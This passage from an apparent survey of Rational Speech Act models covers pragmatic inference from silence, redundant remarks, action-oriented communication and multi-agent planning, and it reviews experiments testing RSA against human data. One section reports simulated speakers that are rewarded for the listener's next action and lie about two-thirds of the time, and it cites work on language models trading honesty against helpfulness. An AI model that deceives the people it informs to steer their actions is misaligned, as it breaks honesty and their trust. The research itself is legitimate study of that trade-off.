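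The same formula applies to both problems. A network that loses one message in ten weakens the operator's inference from silence as much as a monitor that has no information on one night in ten does, as long as the monitor doesn't change its behaviour to allow for the losses.

| Chance of hearing nothing whatever the state | Belief in success after silence, α = 1 | The same, α = 7 |
|---|---|---|
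| 0 | 0.993 | more than 0.999999 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.974 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

If the fault rate is *q*, silence can't multiply the odds by more than 1/*q*, however carefully the speaker chooses. A 10 per cent fault rate therefore cuts the odds at α = 7 from 700 million to 1 down to about 183 to 1. The probability in the table hardly changes, but the chance of an undetected failure rises from negligible to about one in 184, which may matter a great deal for a backup.

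People take a speaker's knowledge into account when they interpret what she leaves out. Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this in 2013 with stories about small sets of objects. In one, Laura receives three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. She says on the phone how many she has looked at, and adds that some have cheques inside. Fifty participants divided 100 dollars among the possible numbers of cheques, based on how likely they thought each was. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet less on three cheques than on two, as if her not saying "all" were evidence against three. When she had looked at only one or two letters, they no longer bet more on two cheques than on three.

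A second experiment, also with fifty people, used number words and found a more exact pattern. Suppose Laura has looked at two of the three letters and says that one has a cheque. If she means exactly one of those two, the third letter could still contain a cheque, so the total could be one or two but not three. Participants bet significantly more on one than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. Across both experiments, the average bets correlated at 0.96 with the predictions of an RSA model in which the speaker may have partial knowledge.

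For that comparison, Goodman and Stuhlmüller left out trials in which participants had not accepted the story's account of what Laura knew. Such doubts were common; when she had looked at only two of the three letters, participants bet an average of about 35 dollars in 100 that she knew the exact number. A version of the model that used each participant's own view of her knowledge fitted the full data almost as well, with a correlation of 0.95. In these experiments Laura spoke but didn't use a particular word, so they don't directly test the reasoning about complete silence, though it has the same form.

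### Silence as a message between computers

Computer scientists have deliberately used silence to communicate for decades, and their version of the inference deals in certainties instead of probabilities. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) studies networks of processes (running programs) that share a clock and may crash. Its simplest rule assumes that nothing fails and that a process always sends a message by a known time if some condition is false. If no message has arrived by the latest possible delivery time, the receiver knows that the condition is true.

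Without a deadline, a receiver can't tell silence from a message that is still on its way. RSA's null utterance hides this problem because the model has the listener observe silence at a definite moment. When agents can send messages at any time, there is no such moment, so they would need to agree on a time limit before silence could mean anything.

If the sender may have crashed, the receiver learns from silence only that either the condition is true or the sender has failed. Sometimes that is enough. In one standard task, a group of databases must all commit to a transaction or all abort it, and a crash is an acceptable reason to abort. Where it isn't enough, the network can use several senders. Suppose at most *f* processes can crash, and each of *f* + 1 processes would report any problem it knew of. At least one of them is still working, so if all of them are silent, there is no problem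 to report.

Goren and Moses also proved a necessary condition for learning from silence, the Silent Choir theorem. A process can learn another's starting value without a chain of messages between them only if more than *f* processes have crashed or could have heard the value. Enough processes must therefore hear about a fact before their silence can confirm it to the others.

They applied this to the database task in its usual case, where every database votes to commit and nothing crashes. Their protocol, called Stealth, has three rounds:

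1. Every database that votes to commit sends a message to a coordinator.
2. If the coordinator hears from all of them, it sends a message to *f* others.
3. The coordinator and those *f* databases say nothing unless something has gone wrong. Any database that hears nothing in this round commits.

With 100 databases and at most 5 crashes, Stealth needs 104 messages in the usual case, the fewest possible. A protocol that didn't use silence would need at least 198. An earlier protocol also needed only 104 but took 110 rounds to finish, whereas Stealth decides in 3.

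Using silence to save messages in ordinary cases means that unusual cases require more of them. When something goes wrong, Stealth's databases broadcast error messages, ask for clarification and run a further procedure to agree on a decision. The monitor makes the same trade-off by sending messages only when something fails.

RSA has no equivalent of a fixed maximum number of crashes, but extra sources still help. Suppose two monitors check the same backup at α = 7, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being silent whatever the result. If both are silent, the odds of success are about 1,760 to 1, compared with 183 to 1 for a single monitor. This assumes the monitors fail independently. If a power cut could stop both, the second silence would be much weaker evidence of success.

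### Mentioning what everyone expected

If speakers normally leave out what listeners expect, listeners have reason to wonder why a speaker would mention it. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested this with 2,100 participants and 24 short stories about everyday activities. In one story, John comes home from the grocery store and talks to his roommate Susan about the trip. Susan tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Participants then rated how often John usually pays when he goes shopping, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other participants answered the same question without reading the remark.

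The three experiments, with 700 people each, differed only in how Susan made the remark:

| Form of the remark | Average rating without it | Average rating with it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.79 | 72.37 | 13.42 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.71 | 73.84 | 10.87 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.59 | 80.30 | 5.29 |

Kravtchenko and Demberg call this an atypicality inference, in which the reader concludes that John must not usually pay, since otherwise Susan wouldn't have mentioned it. Two comparisons support their explanation. The remark made little difference when the story had already said that John was typically broke and didn't usually pay. Ratings also didn't fall after a remark that he had bought some apples, which shoppers don't always do. Across the stories, ratings fell more when the event was more predictable, as expected if readers compare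 the remark with what they would have assumed anyway.

Even with the exclamation mark, the average rating was 72, so readers as a group still thought that John pays more often than not. Individual ratings varied widely. In a follow-up, *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, participants explained their ratings. Low ratings mostly reflected the expected inference, but a few participants apparently drew it, rejected it and gave a high rating.

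Ryzhova studied this further in a 2026 dissertation, *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans*. When told that somebody ate at a restaurant, some participants suggested that the person usually goes only for drinks or is short of money. Others couldn't find a convincing explanation or didn't react to the redundancy. Giving participants a second task to occupy their attention or memory had no reliable effect on the inference that eating there was unusual for the person. People who scored higher on reasoning tests were somewhat more likely to draw it.

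### An RSA model of the redundant remark

The basic RSA listener can't reproduce this effect, because it infers only whether John paid on this occasion, and the remark settles that. In *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* (2022), Kravtchenko and Demberg added a second unknown, John's habituality *h*, which is the probability that he pays on any given trip. The literal listener and the speaker both take *h* as known, and the pragmatic listener infers it together with the state:

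$$S_1(u\mid s,h)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\log L_0(s\mid u,h)-C(u)\big)$$

$$L_1(s,h\mid u)\propto S_1(u\mid s,h)\,P(s\mid h)\,P(h)$$

They set α to 7 and gave the null utterance a cost of 0, the plain sentence 3, the sentence with an exclamation mark 4 and the "Oh yeah" version 4.5. These costs stand outside the α term. A cost of 3 therefore has the same effect as 3/7, or 0.43 nats, would have inside it, and silence beats the plain sentence once *h* is above about 0.65. If the event did happen, the formula gives the following probabilities for what the speaker does:

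| How habitual the event is | Says nothing | Plain sentence | Exclamation mark | "Oh yeah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 50 per cent | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 per cent | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Kravtchenko and Demberg had no data on speakers to test these predictions, because their participants only interpreted what others had said. The experiments therefore support the idea that listeners expect people to leave out the obvious, but do not show how often people do so.

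As a simplified example of the listener's inference, suppose that 90 per cent of shoppers pay on 95 per cent of their trips and the other 10 per cent pay on half of theirs. A speaker who knows that John paid says so with probability 0.06 if John is a reliable payer and 0.57 if he isn't. A listener who hears "He paid the cashier" and allows for reliable payers paying more often raises the probability that John is unreliable from 0.10 to 0.34.

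The model does not predict the effect of emphasis. A literal listener learns nothing extra from the exclamation mark in "He paid the cashier!", so the speaker has no more reason to use it for an unreliable payer than for a reliable one. The emphatic sentence is therefore less likely than the plain one by the same factor for both kinds of shopper, and both sentences raise the probability to 0.34. But participants' ratings fell more than twice as far with the exclamation mark as with the full stop.

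To repair this, Kravtchenko and Demberg adapted Bergen and Goodman's 2015 noisy-channel model of misheard speech. In their version, the noise is in the listener's attention and memory, so the listener may end up thinking that nobody mentioned the payment. The chance of this is 1 per cent for a plain "He paid" and 0.01 per cent for the emphatic versions. Emphasis is therefore useful to a speaker, especially when the event is unlikely and the listener wouldn't assume it. The pragmatic listener then treats emphasis as a sign of something unusual, and the model reproduces the stronger inference.

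This repair shows only that noise could explain the effect of emphasis. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose error rates that seemed plausible, and they compared only the general shape of the predictions with the ratings. They also acknowledge that they assume exclamation marks serve to hold attention.

The idea of putting more effort into a message so that it is less likely to be misunderstood applies more widely. In *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), the noise depends on the partner, so a speaker is more explicit with someone who understands less, for the same reason she would be in a noisy room.

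### How the result depends on the setup

The rule about silence holds only if the modeller includes a null utterance among the alternatives and gives the literal listener realistic priors. If either is missing, the model of John's shopping gives the opposite result. Without a null utterance, the speaker has to mention the payment whether or not John is reliable, so the listener can't infer anything about his habits from the fact that the speaker mentioned it. The listener learns only that John paid this time, and lowers the probability that he is unreliable from 0.10 to about 0.06.

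A flat prior for L0 causes the same problem. If L0 gives paying and not paying equal chances, regardless of John's habits, silence leaves it equally uncertain whether or not he paid, so the speaker mentions expected and unexpected events equally often. With a flat prior, the backup monitor at α = 7 would be silent after 21 per cent of successes and 21 per cent of failures, and the operator who heard nothing would still be 95 per cent sure of success. Flat priors are common in RSA models of reference games, so a modeller who starts from one of these models and only adds a null utterance won't get a speaker who omits what the listener already expects.

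What silence tells the listener also depends on which other utterances are available. Kravtchenko and Demberg's four utterances include three ways to say that John paid and none to say that he didn't, so a speaker who knows that he didn't pay can only be silent. If John is known to pay 95 per cent of the time, silence in this model lowers the listener's belief that he paid this time, but only to about 94.5 per cent. If the speaker also had a message for "he didn't pay", at the same cost as the plain sentence, silence would make the listener almost certain that he had paid. Designers of agents that treat silence as "all is well" therefore have to give them a message for reporting problems.

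Realistic priors also have a drawback. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022) studied sentences like "Mary came", which people often take to mean that only Mary came. They showed that the basic RSA model can predict the reverse, with a speaker using "Mary came" to convey that both Mary and Peter came. The silence rule explains how this can happen. Suppose Peter comes on 90 per cent of the occasions when Mary does. Adding "and Peter" to "Mary came" then gives the listener only 0.11 nats of information, while adding "but not Peter" gives 2.30. If either addition has an utterance cost of 0.5 nats, the speaker should say just "Mary came" when both came, and add "but Peter didn't" only when Mary came without him.

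By the same reasoning, the backup monitor should report only failures. The monitor's operator can learn that policy in advance, but people who hear "Mary came" often assume the speaker is following a different one. Giving the literal listener realistic priors therefore helps explain why "He paid the cashier" sounds odd, but makes it harder to explain how people interpret "Mary came".

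## Choosing messages for their effect on what the listener does

The backup monitor in the previous section has an epistemic utility, which measures only the accuracy of the operator's beliefs. Most artificial agents are built to perform a task, and their designers care about the listener's beliefs mainly because those beliefs affect what the listener does.

Decision-theoretic utility measures that effect directly. It is the reward the speaker expects from the listener's action after the message, minus the cost of the message:

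$$U(u\mid s)=\sum_a \pi_L(a\mid u)\,R(a,s)-C(u)$$

Here π<sub>L</sub>(*a*|*u*) is the probability that the listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*, and *R*(*a*,*s*) is the reward for that action when the true state is *s*. The speaker still chooses messages with the soft-max rule. Sending a message has higher utility than staying silent when it raises the expected reward by more than the message's cost.

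### One blocked corridor

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a warehouse by one of four corridors. Exactly one is blocked, each with probability 1/4, and a camera system can see which. Corridor A is the shortest, so it earns the robot 10 points if open, while each of the others earns 8. A blocked corridor earns nothing. Without a message, the robot takes A because its expected reward is 7.5 points, compared with 6 for any other. Sending a message deducts 1 point.

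| Blocked corridor | Information in naming it | Reward if the camera is silent | Reward if the camera names it, minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 nats | 0 | 7 |
| B, C or D | 1.39 nats | 10 | 9 |

"C is blocked" gives the robot ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information, but the robot would have taken A anyway. The camera should therefore say nothing about C but warn the robot about A. This policy gives an average reward of 9.25 points, compared with 8.5 if the camera always names the blocked corridor and 7.5 if it never does. A speaker with epistemic utility would report all four states or none, depending on the message cost, because they all have the same surprisal.

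The two speakers' silences also mean different things. If the camera chooses between silence and the true message, with α at 1 per point, it is silent 73 per cent of the time when B, C or D is blocked, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time when A is blocked. A pragmatic robot that hears nothing can therefore lower its probability that A is blocked from 0.25 to about 0.0004. An epistemic speaker would be silent equally often in every state, so the robot would learn nothing from its silence.

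This inference depends on the camera knowing the robot's plan. If the robot had really intended to take B, the same silence should raise the robot's probability that B is blocked from 1/4 to 1/3.

One practical advantage of the new utility is that it measures messages and actions in the same units. If a message takes two seconds and a wrong turn wastes thirty, the modeller can compare them directly without deciding how many nats a second is worth. But the effect of a given α now depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling α.

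As in the previous section, a true message can never lower a literal listener's belief in the true state, but it can lead the listener to a worse action. Suppose B is blocked and the camera says, "Either A or B is blocked." The robot's probability that B is blocked rises from 1/4 to 1/2. But the expected reward from A falls to 5 points, so the robot takes C and earns 8 points instead of the 10 it would have earned from A.

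Some researchers define relevance without reference to actions. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* measures it by how much an answer changes the asker's beliefs, regardless of what the speaker believes or what is true. If the question is which corridor is blocked, "C is blocked" is then as relevant as "A is blocked". This measure may suit someone who is just curious, but the camera couldn't use it to decide when to send no message.

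### Speakers who aim at beliefs and speakers who aim at actions

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, compared three speakers:

- The belief-oriented speaker maximizes the listener's log probability for the true state, as in ordinary RSA.
- The action-oriented speaker first decides which action is best for the listener, then maximizes the log probability that the listener takes it.
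- The combined speaker maximizes the listener's expected reward over all the available actions. Its utility is the decision-theoretic one, with no cost for messages.

In one example, a friend is about to step into a busy street. An action-oriented speaker might say, "Cross after that car passes!" A combined speaker might say, "Look both ways!", which leaves the decision to the friend and helps at the next crossing.

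An ordinary reference game can't distinguish these speakers. The listener earns a reward only by picking the target, so anything that makes the listener more confident of the target also makes the right choice more likely. When Sumers and colleagues simulated such a game, all three speakers behaved identically.

They therefore designed a game called signaling bandits, after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a guide helps a tourist choose one of three mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its texture. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid surface 0 and stripes −1. The tourist knows none of these values,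 and the guide may make one claim about one feature's value.

Suppose the mushrooms are red with spots (worth 1), solid red (0) and blue with stripes (−3). If the tourist believes the claim, expects 0 from every other feature and chooses by a soft-max rule with a rationality of 3, the results are as follows:

| Message | True? | Chance of choosing the best mushroom | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
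| "Green is +2" | Yes | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| "Blue is −2" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Spots are +1" | Yes | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| "Spots are +2" | No | Over 0.99 | 0.99 |

The claim about green is true but useless, because there is no green mushroom to choose. The exaggerated claim about spots leads to the highest reward, even though it is false. It helps here only because the tourist sometimes picks what seems to be a worse mushroom by mistake, and exaggerating the value of spots makes that mistake rarer.

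In other cases a lie would help even a tourist who never made such mistakes. Suppose the best mushroom is solid red, and the others are blue with spots and red with stripes. Since solid and red are both worth 0, no single true claim picks out the best mushroom, but the false claim "solid is +2" does.

Sumers and colleagues ran their simulations with coloured shapes in place of mushrooms. The speakers faced each of the 84 possible sets of three from nine objects. In a further simulation, the action-oriented and combined speakers chose a message as if all nine objects were available, and the listener then used that message to choose from sets of three.

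| Speaker | Objects the speaker considers | Share of messages that are true | Reward in the set at hand | Average reward over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | Makes no difference | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action-oriented | The three on offer | 0.33 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | The three on offer | 0.36 | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Action-oriented | All nine | 0.44 | – | 0.75 |
| Combined | All nine | 0.53 | – | 0.95 |

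The belief-oriented speaker never lies, but it chooses randomly among the true messages because each gives the listener the same amount of information. The combined speaker lies roughly two-thirds of the time, which earns it more than twice as much in the set at hand. Its lies leave the listener slightly worse off in other sets than a random true statement would. When it considers all nine objects, it lies less and its messages are much more useful in general.

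Some of this dishonesty comes from randomness in the speakers' choices. With an infinite α, the combined speaker that considers all nine objects always sends the true message that green is worth 2, and the listener's average reward rises to 1.28. The combined speaker that considers only three objects still lies about half the time, but its messages now generalize better than the belief-oriented speaker's, at 0.71 against 0.54. The finding that local lies do more harm than random truths therefore depends on how reliably the speaker chooses the message with the highest utility. An agent rewarded only for the listener's next action has a reason to lie even to a listener it is trying to help, and that reason weakens when the reward covers a wider range of future decisions.

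### How people trade truth against usefulness

Those results came from simulations. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, then ran two experiments with people. Their model gives the speaker a weighted sum of two utilities:

$$U(u\mid s)=\lambda\,U_{\text{reward}}(u\mid s)+(1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{truth}}(u\mid s)-C(u)$$

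The first term is the listener's expected reward, and the second is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. At λ = 0 the speaker chooses messages only for their truth, and at λ = 1 only for the listener's expected reward. Basic RSA rules out false messages altogether, whereas here they only incur a fixed penalty.

In the first experiment, participants chose from 30 messages, covering six features and five possible values for each. They took both truth and usefulness into account. In the second experiment the two conflicted, and participants made a graded trade-off instead of always putting one first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a formal version of the model on co-author Robert Hawkins's website, lists the values of λ that best fitted each group:

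| Group | λ in the first experiment | λ in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Unbiased | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Biased towards relevance | 0.85 | 0.90 |

With these weights, replacing a true message with a false one lowers the weighted truthfulness score by 2(1 − λ), so the lie must gain the listener at least 2(1 − λ)/λ extra points to compensate. This threshold is 1.64 points at λ = 0.55 and 0.22 at λ = 0.90. Exaggerating the value of spots in the earlier example would gain only 0.21 points, so even the group most biased towards relevance should slightly prefer the true claim.

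The unbiased groups had different weights in the two experiments, and both biases changed the weight a lot. People don't seem to have one fixed way of weighing truth against usefulness that a designer could copy into a machine. The first experiment required a message every time, so it can't show whether people stay silent when they have nothing useful to say.

### Planning over many steps

In the corridor example, "C is blocked" is useless only because the robot makes a single trip. Suppose the camera is about to go offline and the robot will, with probability *p*, later set off down C by default. A warning now would raise the reward for that trip from 0 to 8 points, so it is worth its 1-point penalty if *p* is above 1/8. If the camera will stay online, it can wait to see whether the robot needs the warning.

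A standard model for such problems is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a hidden state that the agents' actions can change. At each step, every agent acts and receives its own partial observation, and all of them share one reward. Each agent needs a policy, a rule that selects an action given its beliefs, and the best set of policies maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_{1,t},a_{2,t})\Big]$$

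for two agents, where *t* counts the steps and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A message is then an action whose benefit comes later, through its effect on what the other agent believes and does.

*Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory* (Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to two agents in a maze of 231 squares. Both agents had to reach the ace of spades. An agent could see the card only when standing on it, and didn't know where its partner was. ListenerBot searched and followed advice but never spoke. DialogBot also estimated its partner's beliefs and could say that the card was at the top, bottom, left, right or middle of the board. The meanings of these words came from where human players had stood when they used them.

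The agents received a large reward once both were on the card and a small penalty for every other step, including steps spent talking. Vogel and colleagues tested each pairing from 500 random starting positions, with a limit of 50 moves:

| Pair | Success | Average number of high-level actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two ListenerBots | 84.4% | 19.8 |
| One of each | 87.2% | 17.5 |
| Two DialogBots | 90.6% | 16.6 |

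The mixed pair gained about half as much as the pair of DialogBots because ListenerBot found the card first about half the time and couldn't tell its partner. If the runs were independent, the gap between the top and bottom rows is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance, but the mixed pair's success rate isn't clearly different from either of the others.

The experiment also changed two things at once, since DialogBot could both speak and reason about its partner's beliefs. A bot that announced the card's location whenever it found the card, without reasoning about its partner, might have done as well. The results show that the messages helped, but not how much of the benefit came from modelling the partner.

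DialogBot followed several of Grice's maxims, although it had no rules requiring this. It usually found the card before reporting its location, so its reports were truthful, relevant and informative. When the card was in the lower left corner, it alternated between "left" and "bottom" to make up for having no word for the corner. Early in the planning computation, some draft policies produced false reports about the card or failed to report it. The computation replaced them because they earned less reward.

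Vogel and colleagues didn't test the other half of the maxim of quantity, the instruction to say no more than is required. They expected their models to follow it, but DialogBot had only five single-word messages, so it had little opportunity to say too much. The reward also did little to discourage extra messages, since once DialogBot was standing on the card, talking was penalized no more than any other action. While it was still searching, though, each message used a turn it could have spent looking, and this kind of trade-off becomes important when agents learn to communicate by trial and error.

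### Why exact planning is out of reach

To plan perfectly, DialogBot would have to consider every sequence of actions and observations its partner might have had. Even with two possible observations per step and no uncertainty about actions, there are 2<sup>50</sup> sequences after 50 steps, or about a million billion. Finding the best policies for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, so the hardest cases provably take more than polynomial time.

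Vogel and colleagues used four approximations to turn the problem into one that a single agent could solve:

- They grouped the 231 squares into 16 regions that human players described in similar words. This reduced the possible positions of the two players and the card from about 12.3 million to 4,096.
- DialogBot kept one averaged estimate of its partner's beliefs instead of a separate estimate for each possible history.
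- It assumed that its partner did not reason about DialogBot's beliefs in turn.
- It predicted its partner's movements as if the partner were certain where everything was.

The third approximation plays the same role as RSA's literal listener. It is false in a pair of DialogBots, yet that pair did best.

*Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs* (Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky, 2013), a companion paper by the same group, applied the method to listeners. When the speaker also had more specific messages such as "top left", the listener took plain "top" to exclude the corners. People also tend to use "top" this way, but much less strictly than the listener assumed. The word's literal meaning left as much uncertainty as a choice among about 103 equally likely squares. The listener narrowed this to the equivalent of 11, whereas the places where people said plain "top" were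 equivalent to about 53. Vogel and colleagues also warned that their approximations can cause problems when agents reason through many levels of belief.

### Speech as one more action to plan

Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, drops the assumption that the agents share a reward. The work builds on the interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in which each self-interested agent keeps a model of the others, including their preferences and beliefs. At every step the agent now chooses a message and a physical action together. The value of its belief *b* is

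$$V(b)=\max_{m,a}\Big\{R(b,m,a)+\gamma\sum_{m',o}P(m',o\mid b,a)\,V(b')\Big\}$$

where *m* is the message it sends and *a* its physical action. *R* is the expected immediate reward, including any cost of the message. The agent then receives a message *m*′ and an observation *o*, which change its belief to *b*′. Either message may be empty, and the agent updates its beliefs after silence as it does after speech. To predict what its partner will send, it applies a soft-max rule to the partner's expected utility, as in RSA. The chain of agents modelling agents ends with one that takes messages literally.

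Gmytrasiewicz illustrates the method with a game in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. If both open the door with the gold, each earns 20 points. If both open the door with the tiger, each loses 50, and if they open different doors, each loses 100. They can also listen for growls, which indicate the correct door 60 per cent of the time. Each loses 2 points for every round in which both listen.

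An agent that heard growls only from the left would need seven of them to become 94 per cent sure that the tiger was there, so it could open the other door at step 8. In the worked example, the agents also tell each other their beliefs, and each reaches 94 per cent at step 5, after hearing four growls itself and learning of three from its partner. Three rounds of messages save three rounds of listening, so, ignoring the discount on later rewards, the exchange is worthwhile if the penalty for each message is less than 2 points.

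The agent must avoid counting the same evidence twice. At step 4, its partner reports a belief of 0.77, which is partly based on the agent's own earlier message. If the agent treated the report as independent evidence, its belief would rise to about 0.94. Because the agent keeps track of the reasons for its partner's belief, it reaches the correct value, 0.88.

This calculation covers one favourable sequence of growls, with sincere agents, and does not test performance. Exact planning is at least as hard as in an ordinary interactive POMDP. With *M* possible models of the other agent and *l* levels of reasoning, it involves solving *M*<sup>*l*</sup> single-agent problems. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

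The agents in the tiger game also know from the start what each other's messages mean. *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Its agent learns how an unfamiliar sender uses messages by counting which ones arrive in which states.

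## How well the model predicts what people say and understand

RSA's fit to human data is the main reason for applying it to machines. The fit is good for speakers but much less certain for listeners.

### The 2012 experiment

Frank and Goodman tested their model online by showing each participant a single set of three objects that varied in two features, such as colour and shape. Frank and Goodman's *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) describe three groups, with 745 people in all:

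- Speakers (206 people) bet on which word somebody would use for a marked object.
- Listeners (263) bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue".
- A salience group (276) supplied the prior, which reflects how much each object stands out, by betting after an unknown word.

The model had no parameters to adjust, because Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and gave every word the same cost. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' average bets and at 0.99 with the listeners'. Some of the predictions were trivial, since a word that fits only one object identifies it. Without predictions of 0 and 100 per cent, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

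### A literal listener does as well

A high correlation is evidence that listeners reason about speakers only if a model without such reasoning does worse. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) compared RSA with a baseline listener that takes the word literally, then chooses among the matching objects according to how much each stands out. This baseline is the same as RSA's pragmatic listener with α set to 0. They also noted that only about 17 per cent of Frank and Goodman's items resembled the blue square example, where reasoning about the speaker favours a single object.

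Their first experiment had 3,374 participants, who each saw one set of coloured fish, boots, tables or mitts. The baseline matched listeners' choices significantly better than RSA did:

| Conditions compared | Correlation for RSA | Correlation for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| All, without predictions of 0 and 100 per cent | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Only those where the two models disagree | 0.69 | 0.84 |

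One display contained two blue boots and a blue mitt, and the speaker said "blue". The mitt stands out, and 69 per cent of the salience group chose it, so its prior probability in RSA is 0.69. A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so in RSA, "blue" counts as evidence for the boots and lowers the mitt's probability to 0.58. But 79 per cent of listeners chose the mitt. RSA still gives the mitt the highest probability, but only because the prior outweighs the inference about the speaker.

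The displays that best test this reasoning have a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. They have the same structure as the blue square, blue circle and green square, so whether the word is "blue" or "boot", RSA with equal priors and α at 1 again gives its favourite, the blue boot, a probability of 0.60. Sikos and colleagues ran three experiments with such displays:

| Experiment | Chose RSA's favourite after a colour word | The same, after a shape word |
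|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 46% |
| Second | 64% | 45% |
| Third, with a story about defusing a bomb | 61% | 37% |

Pooling the experiments gives 60 per cent after a colour word, exactly as RSA predicts, but only 43 per cent after a shape word. Participants rated the task as more engaging with the bomb story, but the story didn't make their choices more pragmatic. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun, so an adjective like "blue" surprises them and makes them think about the speaker. Basic RSA doesn't distinguish between nouns and adjectives.

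Speakers did much better. When one word was more informative than the other, they chose it 97 per cent of the time if it named a shape and 89 per cent of the time if it named a colour. People could therefore tell which word was more informative, but they seldom used this knowledge when listening.

Degen cites these experiments as evidence that prior beliefs are decisive in simple reference games. Both RSA and the baseline include these beliefs, so their importance is no reason to prefer RSA.

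### Practice and differences between people

Listeners who see only one display may not realize that thinking about the speaker would help. In a follow-up, *Speak before you listen*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) had 120 people play both roles over 42 trials, half starting as speakers and half as listeners. Those who had already been speakers reliably preferred the object that RSA favours, after both colour and shape words. Those who started as listeners showed no reliable preference, even after many trials in that role.

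Across all trials, RSA's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the choices of the speaker-first group, compared with 0.80 for the baseline. In the listener-first group, the correlations were 0.99 for RSA and 0.90 for the baseline. This is the best evidence from these experiments that including reasoning about speakers improves RSA's predictions, although the researchers used the participants' actual word choices in place of RSA's speaker equation. According to Sikos and colleagues, Franke and Degen also found pragmatic listening on average, in a game that began with some practice as a speaker and had 66 listening trials.

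An average can hide large differences between people. If 60 per cent of listeners choose the blue boot, each listener might have a slight preference for it, as RSA assumes at α = 1, or one in five might always work out the answer while the other four guess. An experiment with one trial per person can't distinguish these possibilities, and the difference matters to anyone designing a machine to talk to a particular person.

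The follow-up offers a little evidence on this point. Among people who spoke first, those who chose more informative words were also somewhat more pragmatic as listeners, with a correlation of 0.20. The other group showed no such link. The analysis counts 120 observations for each group of 60 people, so if each person supplied two, the evidence is weaker than its significance level suggests. Ryzhova's 2026 study found that people with higher reasoning scores were somewhat more likely to draw atypicality inferences, which also suggests real but modest differences between people.

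### Why people say "the small blue pin"

Speakers are informative, but they say more than basic RSA predicts. Suppose a display shows a small blue pin, a big blue pin and a big red pin. "The small pin" would identify the first, but people often say "the small blue pin". They rarely add an unnecessary size, as in "the big red pin". *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which speakers added an unnecessary colour 79 per cent of the time and an unnecessary size 7 per cent of the time.

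With true-or-false meanings, "small" and "small blue" both make the literal listener certain of the target, so they are equally informative. The speaker uses them equally often if the model has no penalty for extra words, and uses the longer one less often if it does. She would prefer the longer one only if the shorter one had a larger penalty, which is implausible.

Degen and colleagues instead use graded meanings. In their example, "small" fits a small pin to degree 0.8 and a big one to degree 0.2, because people may disagree about what counts as small. Colour words are more reliable, with fits of 0.99 and 0.01. The fit of a phrase is the product of the fits of its words. Adding "blue" to "small" therefore still helps a listener who is unsure about size to exclude the red pin.

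| Target | Description | L0's belief in the target, true-or-false meanings | Graded meanings, as published | Graded meanings, simple rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue pin | "small" | 1 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Small blue pin | "small blue" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Big red pin | "red" | 1 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Big red pin | "big red" | 1 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

With no penalty for adding words and a weight of 30 on informativity, the published figures reproduce the rates of 79 and 7 per cent. Degen and colleagues chose the degrees of fit to match those rates, so the agreement doesn't test the model.

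The published figures also match a literal listener who exponentiates the degrees of fit before rescaling them, a step the paper's equations omit. This step makes the listener less certain, and it means an extra word can lower the listener's belief in the target. If the listener only rescales the fits, as the equations state, adding an accurate word never makes a description worse. The speaker would then say "big red" slightly more often than "red" unless the model penalized extra words.

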